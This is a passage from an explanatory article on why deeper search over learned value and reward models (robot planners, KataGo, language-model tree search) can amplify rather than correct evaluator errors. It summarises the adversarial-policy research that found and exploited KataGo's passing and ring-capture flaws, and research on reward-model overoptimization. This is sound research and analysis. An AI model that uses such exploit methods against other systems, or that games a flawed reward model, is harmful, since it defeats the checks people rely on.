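Planning cut the average Gym score by more than half, but the effect varied widely between robots. Walker2d fell from 6,039 points to 169, while Ant stayed about the same. Planning helped on the humanoid tasks with hands.

Poor predictions of movement don't explain the drop. Chang and colleagues compared MR.Q with TD-MPC2, a similar method designed for planning. On a task where a two-legged figure has to run, MR.Q predicted the next state slightly more accurately. The two methods' predictions of total reward were about equally far off, by 12.5 and 12.2 points. Yet planning lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158.

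However, these errors are averages over states that the trained agents visited. They don't measure accuracy on the highest-scoring of 512 candidates, which is where accuracy matters for planning. Two models can have the same average error but differ in how often they badly overrate an unusual action.

Chang and colleagues compared the learned values with the rewards the agents then collected. With planning, MR.Q overestimated in nearly every task, and it did so least in Ant, the only task in that comparison where planning improved the result. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but it overestimated a lot on several tasks where planning hurt it. This is a correlation across a limited number of tasks, but its direction is consistent with the explanation.

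The improved version, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest value, both as a training target and when scoring plans. Taking the minimum lowers scores most where the ten disagree, which is typically where data is scarce. This restored the Gym score to 1.54, compared with 1.46 without planning. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, so planning gained little there, and on one Gym task it took 53 hours of computation instead of 10. The gains on the humanoid tasks were much larger. MRS.Q also includes a few smaller changes, such as removing the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions for exploration.

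Chang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately. With two value functions instead of ten, the Gym score fell by 0.63, and with five it fell by 0.37. Twenty were no better than ten. In the test most relevant to averaging, they kept the minimum in training but scored plans by the mean of the ten value functions. The paper's summary lists a drop of 0.33 on Gym, but its results for the individual robots imply a drop of 0.72, from 1.54 to 0.82. By either figure, averaging the ten value functions protected the planner much less than taking their minimum.

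### Bad scores or missing experience?

The drop from 1.46 to 0.67 reflects more than the effect of choosing actions with a faulty evaluator. Chang and colleagues used the planner throughout training, so it also determined what data the value function learned from. Hallak and colleagues, by contrast, began the search only after their agents had finished learning.

This matters because MR.Q updates the value of an action by adding the reward received to the value of the action its policy network would take next. When the planner controls the robot, it often chooses a different action, so the value function often has no data on the results of the policy network's actions. Overestimates of those actions can persist because they go untried. The unfamiliar actions here include the ones the policy network would have chosen, whereas for the frozen Atari agents they were the ones the search chose.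 Even the test of minimum against mean doesn't separate the two causes, since changing how the planner scores plans also changes the data it collects.

An older negative result shows that missing experience can do harm even when the simulator is accurate. *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined a nearly perfect learned Atari simulator with a search of up to five steps and a learned value at the leaves. After more than a year of work, the method beat ordinary Q-learning only in Pong.

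They explain this with a small game in which a fish looks for a bucket of gold and must avoid sharks. A fish without search swims into the sharks, gets a penalty and soon learns to stay away. A fish that looks two steps ahead sees the sharks and turns aside, so it gets no penalty and its value function still gives a high value to swimming towards them. On a 10×10 grid with an exact simulator, searching one or two steps gave better results at first but worse ones in the long run. Searching ten steps, the full width of the grid, gave the best results.

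Hallak and colleagues' experiment rules this explanation out for their agents, which were no longer learning. For MR.Q, both causes may have contributed. A direct test would be to train MR.Q without the planner, then add the planner and measure how much of the drop remains.

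## When deeper search corrects systematic error

In the fish game, a ten-step search worked best, probably because a search that long can reach the sharks and the gold. Its choices then depend mostly on real rewards rather than on the faulty value function. More simulations can therefore reduce systematic error if they add information the evaluator lacked, such as the real result of a game, exact rewards collected along the way, or a later position that the model scores correctly.

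### Mixing in real results

Suppose a share w of the rollouts through an action end in a true result, and the model scores the rest with bias b. The average then approaches

w·v + (1 − w)·(v + b) = v + (1 − w)·b

In the running example, A is better by 0.1 but the evaluator overrates B by 0.15, so a program with 1,000 rollouts per action chooses A only 1% of the time. If half the rollouts under each action end in true results, the relative bias falls to 0.075 and the program chooses A 87% of the time. The break-even share of true results is one third. Below that, extra rollouts make the wrong choice more likely, so a larger search budget helps only if it raises that share.

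True results can even make the choice worse if rollouts reach them more often for one action than for another. Suppose actions A and B have true values of 0.55 and 0.45, and the evaluator overrates both by 0.2. That error alone wouldn't change their ranking. But if 80% of A's rollouts reach a true result and none of B's do, A averages 0.59 and B averages 0.65. The program then picks B, the worse action, because the true results removed most of A's overestimate and none of B's.

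The formula also assumes that the lines reaching the end are well played, which random playouts aren't.

In a game, w depends mainly on how close the end is. A program that considers five moves per turn has 625 lines to examine with four moves left, about 390,000 with eight and about 244 million with twelve. A thousand times as much computation therefore lets it search only about four moves deeper.

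### Exact rewards and discounting

Many tasks pay rewards along the way. A search of depth H then scores a line as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H · (the model's value for the leaf)

where γ is the discount per step. If the rewards are exact, a bias of b at the leaf adds only γ^H·b to the total. With γ = 0.99, ten steps leave 90% of the leaf's bias and a hundred steps leave 37%. With γ = 0.9, ten steps leave 35%.

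Deeper search improves the choice by replacing predicted rewards with known ones. Discounting alone doesn't help, because it shrinks the leaf's true value and its bias by the same factor. If two actions earn identical rewards for the first H steps, the comparison still depends only on the leaf values, and the wrong action still ranks higher.

If a model also predicts the rewards, deeper search can add error. When each predicted reward is too high by e, the errors over H steps add up to e·(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ten steps add about 0.096 but remove only 0.014 from a leaf bias of 0.15.

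Go has no intermediate rewards and usually no discount, so γ^H is 1 at any depth. A deeper search can then reduce the bias only by reaching the end of the game or positions that the network scores more accurately.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

With a fixed search depth H, the search in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* can still be wrong by up to γ^H·ε₀ however many simulations it runs, where γ is the discount factor and ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error. A one-step search adds each action's reward to γ times the evaluator's value for the next state, then takes the highest total. Each total is wrong by at most γ·ε₀, so their maximum is too. Each further step multiplies this bound by γ, which gives γ^H·ε₀ after H steps.

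If each action's estimated value is wrong by at most γ^H·ε₀, search is certain to choose the better of two actions once their true values differ by more than 2γ^H·ε₀. For a difference of 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.15, this requires searching 11 steps deep if γ = 0.9 but 110 steps if γ = 0.99. With two actions per step, a complete tree has 2,048 leaves at 11 steps and about 10³³ at 110 steps.

The theorem fixes H before the search begins, so n simulations reduce only the sampling error, at best in proportion to 1/√n. The proof also assumes bounded rewards and a finite set of actions with predictable effects. Because ε₀ is the largest error over all states, the guarantee is weak for a network that is accurate on average but badly wrong about one rare kind of position.

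*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani et al., 2020) extends this to two-player games and adds retraining. It proves that a deep enough search can shrink the value model's error by any chosen factor. A new model then learns from the search results and is used in the next search, so the error falls geometrically from round to round.

The guarantee depends on two further conditions. First, the new model must generalize to positions it hasn't seen. Shah and colleagues analyse a model that predicts from the nearest training examples. In that model, generalizing can multiply the error by four, so the search has to shrink the error eightfold for each round to halve it. Second, training must cover a representative set of positions from the whole space, which they ensure by sampling at random. If ten numbers describe a position, halving the final error this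 way takes roughly 16,000 times as many samples.

Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves don't meet the coverage condition, because they train mostly on positions that their own style of play produces.

### Two flaws in KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for its weaknesses by training other programs to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers found two flaws, which search affected differently.

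One attacker made KataGo's network pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, so the attacker passed as well and won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo without search lost this way 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. When KataGo searched with 8 visits (simulations) per move, the attacker's win rate fell from 100% to 15%. A slower version of the attacker, which also simulated KataGo's search, still won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Search probably helped because the true result was only two moves away. If KataGo passes and the opponent passes, the rules determine the score, so the search no longer relies on the network's estimate.

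Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick and trained a new attacker. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. The table gives its results against KataGo with the block removed.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
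| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players, and that ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two win rates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, so the benefit of the final tenfold increase is uncertain. Still, deeper search clearly helped somewhat but did not fix the problem.

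### Why ten million visits helped so little

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often until one move before. The network made the same error at nearly every leaf where the ring was still on the board, so averaging couldn't remove it. Only search lines that reached the capture produced positions where the loss was obvious.

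The network still rated the ring as safe, so the opponent's moves that prepare the capture barely lowered KataGo's score, and the search had little reason to prefer them to dozens of harmless alternatives. When the search did find a capture, it averaged that one low score with many high ones.

Wang and colleagues measured how far ahead KataGo had to search. For 25 lost games at each of two search levels, they found KataGo's last chance to save the game and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used little search and 8.4 when it used ten million visits. The attacker in the ten-million-visit games had more training and had probably learned to set deeper traps. If KataGo considered five candidate moves at each turn, going from 4,096 visits to ten million would deepen its search by fewer than five moves, and the deeper traps would offset part of that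 gain.

Depth is only part of the explanation. Six of the games had traps only three moves long, and KataGo had lost them with 1,600 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues searched the same positions with more visits, 5,000 solved none of the six, 500,000 solved five, and the last needed more than a million. A three-move trap shouldn't need that many visits if the search concentrates on the right moves, so the visits were probably going to other moves.

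These tests on fixed positions are better evidence about search than the win rates. The attacker assumes an opponent without search, so its win rate can fall because it predicts a deep-searching KataGo less well. Its win rate can also fall because KataGo builds fewer rings when it searches more, even if it judges them no better. On ten positions chosen by an expert, all lost at 1,600 visits, the number where KataGo ranked a winning move first rose as follows.

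| Visits | Positions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Search does correct this error, though slowly. But these positions came from an early attacker that had trained only against small searches. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final attacker while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

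As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, KataGo would never make these mistakes with unlimited search, because every line would end in a result that the rules decide. Search can correct errors this way only in tasks that have such results. If a reward model scores the endings too, w stays at zero however long the search runs.

### After retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

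In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the contest with later networks and other defences. They also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different network design from KataGo's. They trained new attackers against each. All the results below are for attacks on rings. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

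| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor, but it still lost more than half its games to a new attack that used a larger, longer ring. These variants look much alike to a person and are equally easy for a person to defend against. Tseng and colleagues infer that what the networks learn about one kind of ring doesn't carry over smoothly to the next, which is the condition the retraining theorem requires.

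Some of the attacks worked well only when the defender searched little. Another attacker beat the network from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining can therefore leave errors small or shallow enough for a moderate search to correct, although the 56% result shows that it doesn't always do so.

KataGo has since changed. According to its training project's update log, strong new networks arrived in March and April 2026, a July release added support for transformers, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The project describes the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The log contains no results against trained attackers, and there seems to be no published test of these networks, so it is unclear whether they still misjudge rings.

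Their higher ratings don't show whether they still have the flaw, because the ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which aren't designed to exploit it. The new design doesn't settle the question either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested a hybrid of the old and new designs, which they describe as more robust on such positions but still vulnerable.

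### An opponent that looks for the flaw

The attack results show how badly KataGo can do, but they don't measure how often its error matters in ordinary play. The error loses KataGo 97% of games against this attacker, but may lose it almost none against a normal opponent. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the attacker could query KataGo's network without limit. Go players had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, apparently without anyone exploiting its error with rings of stones.

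A search that maximises a learned score falls between a normal opponent and an attacker. It favours options the evaluator overrates, as an attacker does, but it usually starts afresh at each decision instead of spending months learning where the errors are. The KataGo win rates therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often an ordinary search will go wrong. The way KataGo's search responded to positions with a shared, long-lasting error does carry over, because the search was the same whether a position arose by design or by accident.

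The flaw also appears in other networks. Without retraining, the attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. An expert player on Wang's team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Recovering from one misleading reward

KataGo's search had to correct its overestimate of a bad line. A search can also neglect a good line because another one gave good results early, and *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) shows how long that can take to correct.

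In their example, every position has two moves. At the root, move B leads at once to a reward α between 0 and 1. Move A leads to a reward of 1, but only at a single position at depth d, and everything else on A's side is worth zero. The search uses AlphaZero's selection rule with no preference between moves. With their choice of constant, the rule picks the move with the larger value of

Q + √N / (n + 1)

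where Q is the move's average reward, n its number of visits and N the number of visits to the root.

Until the search finds the large reward, A's average is zero, while B's total is always at least α. The search therefore returns to A only when √N/(n_A + 1) is at least α. Nothing distinguishes one position on A's side from another, so the search has to work through all the shallower ones first, which takes at least 2^(d−1) visits to A. Putting the two together gives

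N ≥ (α · 2^(d−1))²

Breadth-first search ignores rewards and examines the tree level by level, so it needs at most 2^(d+1) steps to find the large reward at depth d. One misleading reward makes MCTS need roughly the square of that number. With α = 0.5 and the large reward at depth 11, breadth-first search needs at most 4,096 steps, while MCTS needs at least 262,144. At depth 21, the figures are about 4 million and 275 billion.

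The reward at B is real in this example, but an overrated position with the same score would mislead the search in the same way. UCB1 would do far worse, because its allowance for neglected actions grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulations, N. For A to get 1,024 visits against a lead of 0.5, √(2 ln N / 1,024) has to reach 0.5, which takes about 10⁵⁵ simulations.

A policy network can shorten or lengthen the delay. If it gives A a probability of 5% instead of 50%, A's bonus is a tenth as large, and reaching the same number of visits takes a hundred times as many simulations. A similar effect may have slowed KataGo's search at the opponent's turns, where the search neglected the capturing line, whose value became apparent only at the end.

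Search can take much longer to overcome several misleading rewards than one. Orseau and colleagues cite earlier results on a chain of positions leading to the best reward, where the reward for leaving the chain gets slightly smaller at each step. On this chain, MCTS algorithms, including AlphaZero's, can take time doubly exponential in the depth d of the best reward, roughly 2^(2^d).

Orseau and colleagues' own method divides its effort among searches that start from different positions in the tree, in proportion to weights that can come from rewards. A misleading reward can therefore divert some of the computation, but not nearly all of it. In the two-move example, the method needs at most (1 + α)·2^(d+1) steps, or 6,144 at depth 11 with α = 0.5. They caution that this doesn't make it better than MCTS in general, particularly in tasks with an opponent or chance events.

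## Evidence from tree search over language-model reasoning

If a language model's final answer can't be checked, a reward model has to score it too, so a larger search adds no verified results. Some tasks allow a check, such as running a program against its tests. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that search works best on such tasks, with typical gains of 10–40% over a single answer. They also report that extra search can lower accuracy when the reward model's scores correlate only weakly with correctness.

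### How the tree is built

The root of the tree is the question, and an action is the next piece of text, or step. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), for example, a step is either a line of text or a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). Each node holds the question and all the steps written so far, and a node is terminal once it contains a final answer. Adding a given step to a given node always produces the same text, so the only randomness is in which steps the language model writes.

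A program can list every legal move in Go but not every possible next sentence, so in the expansion step it has the language model generate a handful of continuations, often between 5 and 25. The search can choose only among those. Shorter steps let it abandon a mistake sooner but create more nodes to score. At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues describe some trees in which every node is a complete solution and each edge is a rewrite.

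Two kinds of model can score a partial answer. A value model predicts the chance that the final answer will be right. A process reward model (PRM) usually estimates whether the steps so far are correct. These scores can differ because a correct step can belong to an approach that doesn't reach the right answer. An MCTS program can back up either kind of score directly, or it can have the language model finish the answer and then score the result.

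### Random variation and shared preferences

If 60% of the completions from a partial answer reach the correct answer, a single completion is a very noisy estimate of that 60%, and averaging more completions reduces the noise. A process reward model (PRM) gives a fixed text the same score each time, so its errors can average out only across different texts, and only if the errors on those texts are unrelated.

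Several measurements suggest that errors in process reward models (PRMs) are related to one another. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that PRMs of several designs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It traces this partly to the training data. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake, so "correct" labels outnumber "incorrect" ones and the model learns to score steps too highly.

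*EST-PRM* (2026) changed 4,687 solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness and rescored them with five public models. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to changes in step position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to added steps. If a model gives solutions higher scores for added steps, averaging its scores over many such solutions wouldn't remove the error.

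The evidence on length and fluency is less clear. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that PRMs tend to favour long-winded steps, and notes that step length varies more than solution length (standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens). But this variation doesn't show that longer steps get higher scores. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two PRMs hardly reacted to changes of wording that kept the meaning, but that each missed a different kind of logical fault. Qwen's model failed to penalise a solution to a different question but partly detected invented reasoning, and Skywork's model did the reverse. So rewording a correct solution may matter little, but a wrong solution written in the usual style can still pass.

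As before, only the difference in bias between branches affects the choice. Continuations of one partial answer come from the same language model and tend to look alike, so the reward model's general preference for that style largely cancels between them. But a preference for extra steps still favors a branch with twelve steps over one with five.

### The best-of-n curves

Best-of-n is the simplest search over answers and uses no tree. The language model writes n complete answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as n grows. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million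 to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected answers with a small model and scored the selected answers with the large one.

The true reward first rose and then fell. They described its gain over a single answer by

R = d · (α − βd), with d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally writes, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

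Best-of-n is a gentle form of search because d grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.2 for 10 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the gain peaked at 1,000 answers, it would return to zero at about 50 billion according to the formula.

Gao and colleagues also showed that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, and Gui and colleagues later proved the same for a wider range of noise distributions. The decline needs either noise with some other distribution or errors that depend on the answer.

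These curves are now four years old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data, which the original study had left open. They prove that when true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no method of selection can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is d², M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1. The ceiling therefore stops rising once n is roughly proportional to M, and the benefit of considering ten times as many answers runs out unless the reward model has about ten times as much data.

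Tests of this law's form used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem sets a limit on the gain, though, and doesn't prove that true reward must fall beyond that limit.

### Tree search against best-of-n

A tree search uses the reward model at every step, so it depends on the scores more than best-of-n does. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether this helps or hurts. They used one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process reward model (PRM) made for it, on 23 problem sets such as GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (competition maths). The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 sets.

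| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 answers, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, cumulative PRM score | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 answers | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

No tree search did better than best-of-8. The differences for MCTS and beam search were not statistically significant, but both generated considerably more text. The language model generated at least one correct answer 79.8% of the time, so the process reward model failed to select an available correct answer in about 7% of cases.

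Trying harder to maximise the PRM's score didn't help either. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 left accuracy about the same. Cinquin and colleagues also built a method that kept sampling candidates for a step until the expected improvement in the PRM's score was too small to justify another sample. Its accuracy was 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how it set that threshold, both significantly below best-of-8.

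Greedy best-first search did far worse than the other methods. It always extends the highest-scoring partial answer in the tree, so it has to compare scores from different depths. It also reached fewer complete answers, so its 46% doesn't measure the PRM's accuracy alone.

### Does the PRM get worse with depth?

Cinquin and colleagues measured how closely the PRM's score for a partial answer correlated with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores were less reliable when more steps remained. This doesn't match their summary, which says that reliability "degrades with reasoning depth".

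The researchers think MCTS had the best average rank among the tree searches because it never relied on the process reward model's scores for partial answers, which are less reliable than its scores for complete ones. Their version ran each simulation to a complete answer and backed up only the score for that answer.

The falling correlation is weaker evidence of a fault in the PRM than it looks. Suppose an evaluator knew exactly the chance v that each partial answer would end correctly. Its correlation with the outcome would be

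SD(v) / SD(outcome)

because the outcome equals v plus chance. If 70% of answers are right, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46. The perfect evaluator would then have a correlation of 0.5 if v had a standard deviation of 0.23, and 0.37 if it had one of 0.17. Early in a solution, v varies less because less has been decided, so even perfect scores would predict the outcome less well. To measure the PRM's own error, one would have to complete each partial answer many times and compare the score with the share of completions that were right.

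The PRM's scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on the other sets. The difference persisted until about 30 steps from the end, where both correlations were equally low. This is the distribution shift that also affected the Atari and robot-control agents.

### When pruning removes the right answer

Measuring accuracy at different budgets is the more direct test. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes independent answers without any scoring. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final answer is correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling on the MATH problems, in percentage points, with 1 and with 32 final answers. Level 5 problems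 are the hardest.

| Scorer and number of answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

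Search helped at every difficulty level with one final answer but fell behind at every level with 32, and by more on the harder problems, where it should be most useful. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, depending on the language model and problem set, the program at some stage generated at least one partial answer that could still lead to the right result but discarded all such answers.

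The comparison somewhat overstates how much coverage is lost to scorer error. The 32 answers from a beam search often share their early steps, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent attempts, and even a search that pruned at random would lose some coverage this way. Coverage also differs from accuracy, because a user who needs one answer still has to choose among the 32, and repeated sampling doesn't help with that choice.

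A follow-up test gives better evidence about the errors themselves. At each stage, the search normally kept the 8 highest-scoring of 64 partial answers. Yu and colleagues instead drew 8 at random, favoring higher scores, and varied how strongly the score affected the draw. At the weakest setting, an answer scored 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0. This nearly random selection still kept a viable partial answer more often than taking the top 8 did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the Level 5 problems absent from training.

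Independent noise with an ordinary distribution can't produce this result, because selecting on a noisy score is on average at least as good as selecting at random. Either the value model tended to score wrong partial answers higher than correct ones, or its errors were shared across partial answers. Shared errors seem more likely. If the model scores one early step too high, it probably also scores everything written after that step too high, and continuations of the same mistake can fill all eight places.

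Yu and colleagues also had the language model finish each partial answer once, then used the same value model to score the complete answer rather than the partial one. This kept a viable partial answer 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often, even though a single completion adds noise. The result fits the finding that scores are more reliable near the end of an answer.

### Where search helps, and where it levels off

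*Rewarding Curse* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to tree search. The experiments used a small general model, Qwen2.5-3B, with two Skywork reward models, one that scored complete answers and one PRM. Beam search needs scores for partial answers, so the paper reports beam search results only with the PRM.

| Method | GSM8K, complete answers | MATH, complete answers | GSM8K, PRM | MATH, PRM |
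|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.2% | 46.2% | 78.2% | 46.2% |
| Majority vote | 82.8% | 64.2% | 82.8% | 64.2% |
| Best-of-n | 83.0% | 64.6% | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| MCTS | 91.8% | 66.6% | 94.8% | 70.6% |
| Beam search | – | – | 94.6% | 72.6% |

With the PRM, MCTS scored 9.4 points higher than best-of-n on MATH, whereas Cinquin and colleagues found no gain. The two studies used different language models, PRMs, problem sets and budgets, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Qwen2.5-3B is the weaker model and probably has more to gain from abandoning a bad start. Dalal and colleagues' PRM-guided beam search likewise helped the weakest of their three models most.

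But accuracy in the *Rewarding Curse* experiments didn't keep improving as the budget grew. It levelled off after about 50 answers for best-of-n and earlier for MCTS, while the chance of having at least one correct answer kept rising for both. Larger trees could even lower accuracy. The best width was 5 children per node, and the best maximum depth was 3 or 5 steps.

Li and colleagues found that on most questions, the language model had given the highest-scoring wrong answer fewer than five times. They suggest that reward models overrate such answers because they are rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the count doesn't prove it, because if most wrong answers are rare, the highest-scoring one will usually be rare even if the reward model doesn't favor rare answers. Higher sampling temperatures, which produce more rare wrong answers, did lower best-of-n accuracy, while majority-vote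 accuracy didn't fall much until the temperature was high.

They also found that selecting answers with a reward model did worse than majority voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. This need not contradict the coverage results, where hard problems suffered most, because the baselines differ. Li and colleagues classed a question as hardest if the model answered it correctly at most once in ten tries. A majority vote almost always fails on such questions, so even an unreliable scorer can beat it.

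In a table, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends MCTS only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. A fixed threshold is probably too simple, because average accuracy doesn't show how often the reward model is wrong about the candidates it scores highest.

### The same value network with a different search

In all these studies, a poor result could come from the scores or from how the search used them. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, kept the scores the same and changed the search. They trained a value network for Llama 2 7B and used it in an AlphaZero-style MCTS and in their own variant, ReSCALE. They tested both on GSM8K and Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

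ReSCALE changes how the root divides its simulations. The AlphaZero rule keeps favouring whichever action leads, whereas ReSCALE uses Sequential Halving, a method for finding the best of several options with a fixed budget. With 8 candidate actions and 24 simulations, for example, it runs three rounds of 8 simulations:

1. All 8 candidates get one simulation each, and the worse half drops out.
2. The remaining 4 get two each, and again half drop out.
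3. The last 2 get four each, and the program takes the better one.

With 1,000 simulations in total, each candidate would get about 42 before the first cut, so an early leader can't take simulations away from the others before then. ReSCALE also adds random Gumbel noise to the language model's preferences when it picks the candidates, and it uses a different selection rule below the root.

The table gives the average accuracy over several settings at each budget.

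| Task and tokens per question | AlphaZero-style | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24, 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24, 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24, 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search scored 3.1 points lower at the large budget than at the medium one. This left it level with best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with only 3,500 tokens. ReSCALE, using the same value network, scored 4.8 points higher than the AlphaZero-style search at the large budget. In a separate test with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Restoring AlphaZero's rule at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

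So the evaluator wasn't the only cause of the decline. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, in the trees behind wrong answers, the AlphaZero-style search had put most of its visits into a few actions, and that this concentration increased with the budget. They compare the decline to lookahead pathology.

This doesn't rule out error in the value network, however. Concentrating search on the highest-scoring action is usually harmless if the scores are right. The loss probably required both an action wrongly scored highest and a rule that seldom rechecked the alternatives. Sequential Halving can correct the ranking if more simulations would reveal the error. But if the network overrates everything under one action by more than the true gap between that action and the best one, the overrated action will score highest in every round.

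The larger budgets increased the width and depth of the tree as well as the number of simulations, so the decline can't be attributed to simulations alone. The experiment is also limited by its use of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Qwen2.5-3B, with less than half as many parameters, gets 78.2% on GSM8K from a single answer, well above the best result here. ReSCALE's improvement from the medium to the large budget on GSM8K was only 0.5 points, less than the spread between settings, so its accuracy is better described as steady than as improving.

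### Backtracking with an imperfect scorer

Small errors can also build up along a solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a language model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, where a text is correct if it contains no *c*. A sampler chooses each letter in proportion to the model's probability times the estimated value of the resulting text. With exact values, it would never write *c* and would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the value network overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters the difference is hardly noticeable, but over 10,000 the number of *a*'s is almost five standard deviations too high.

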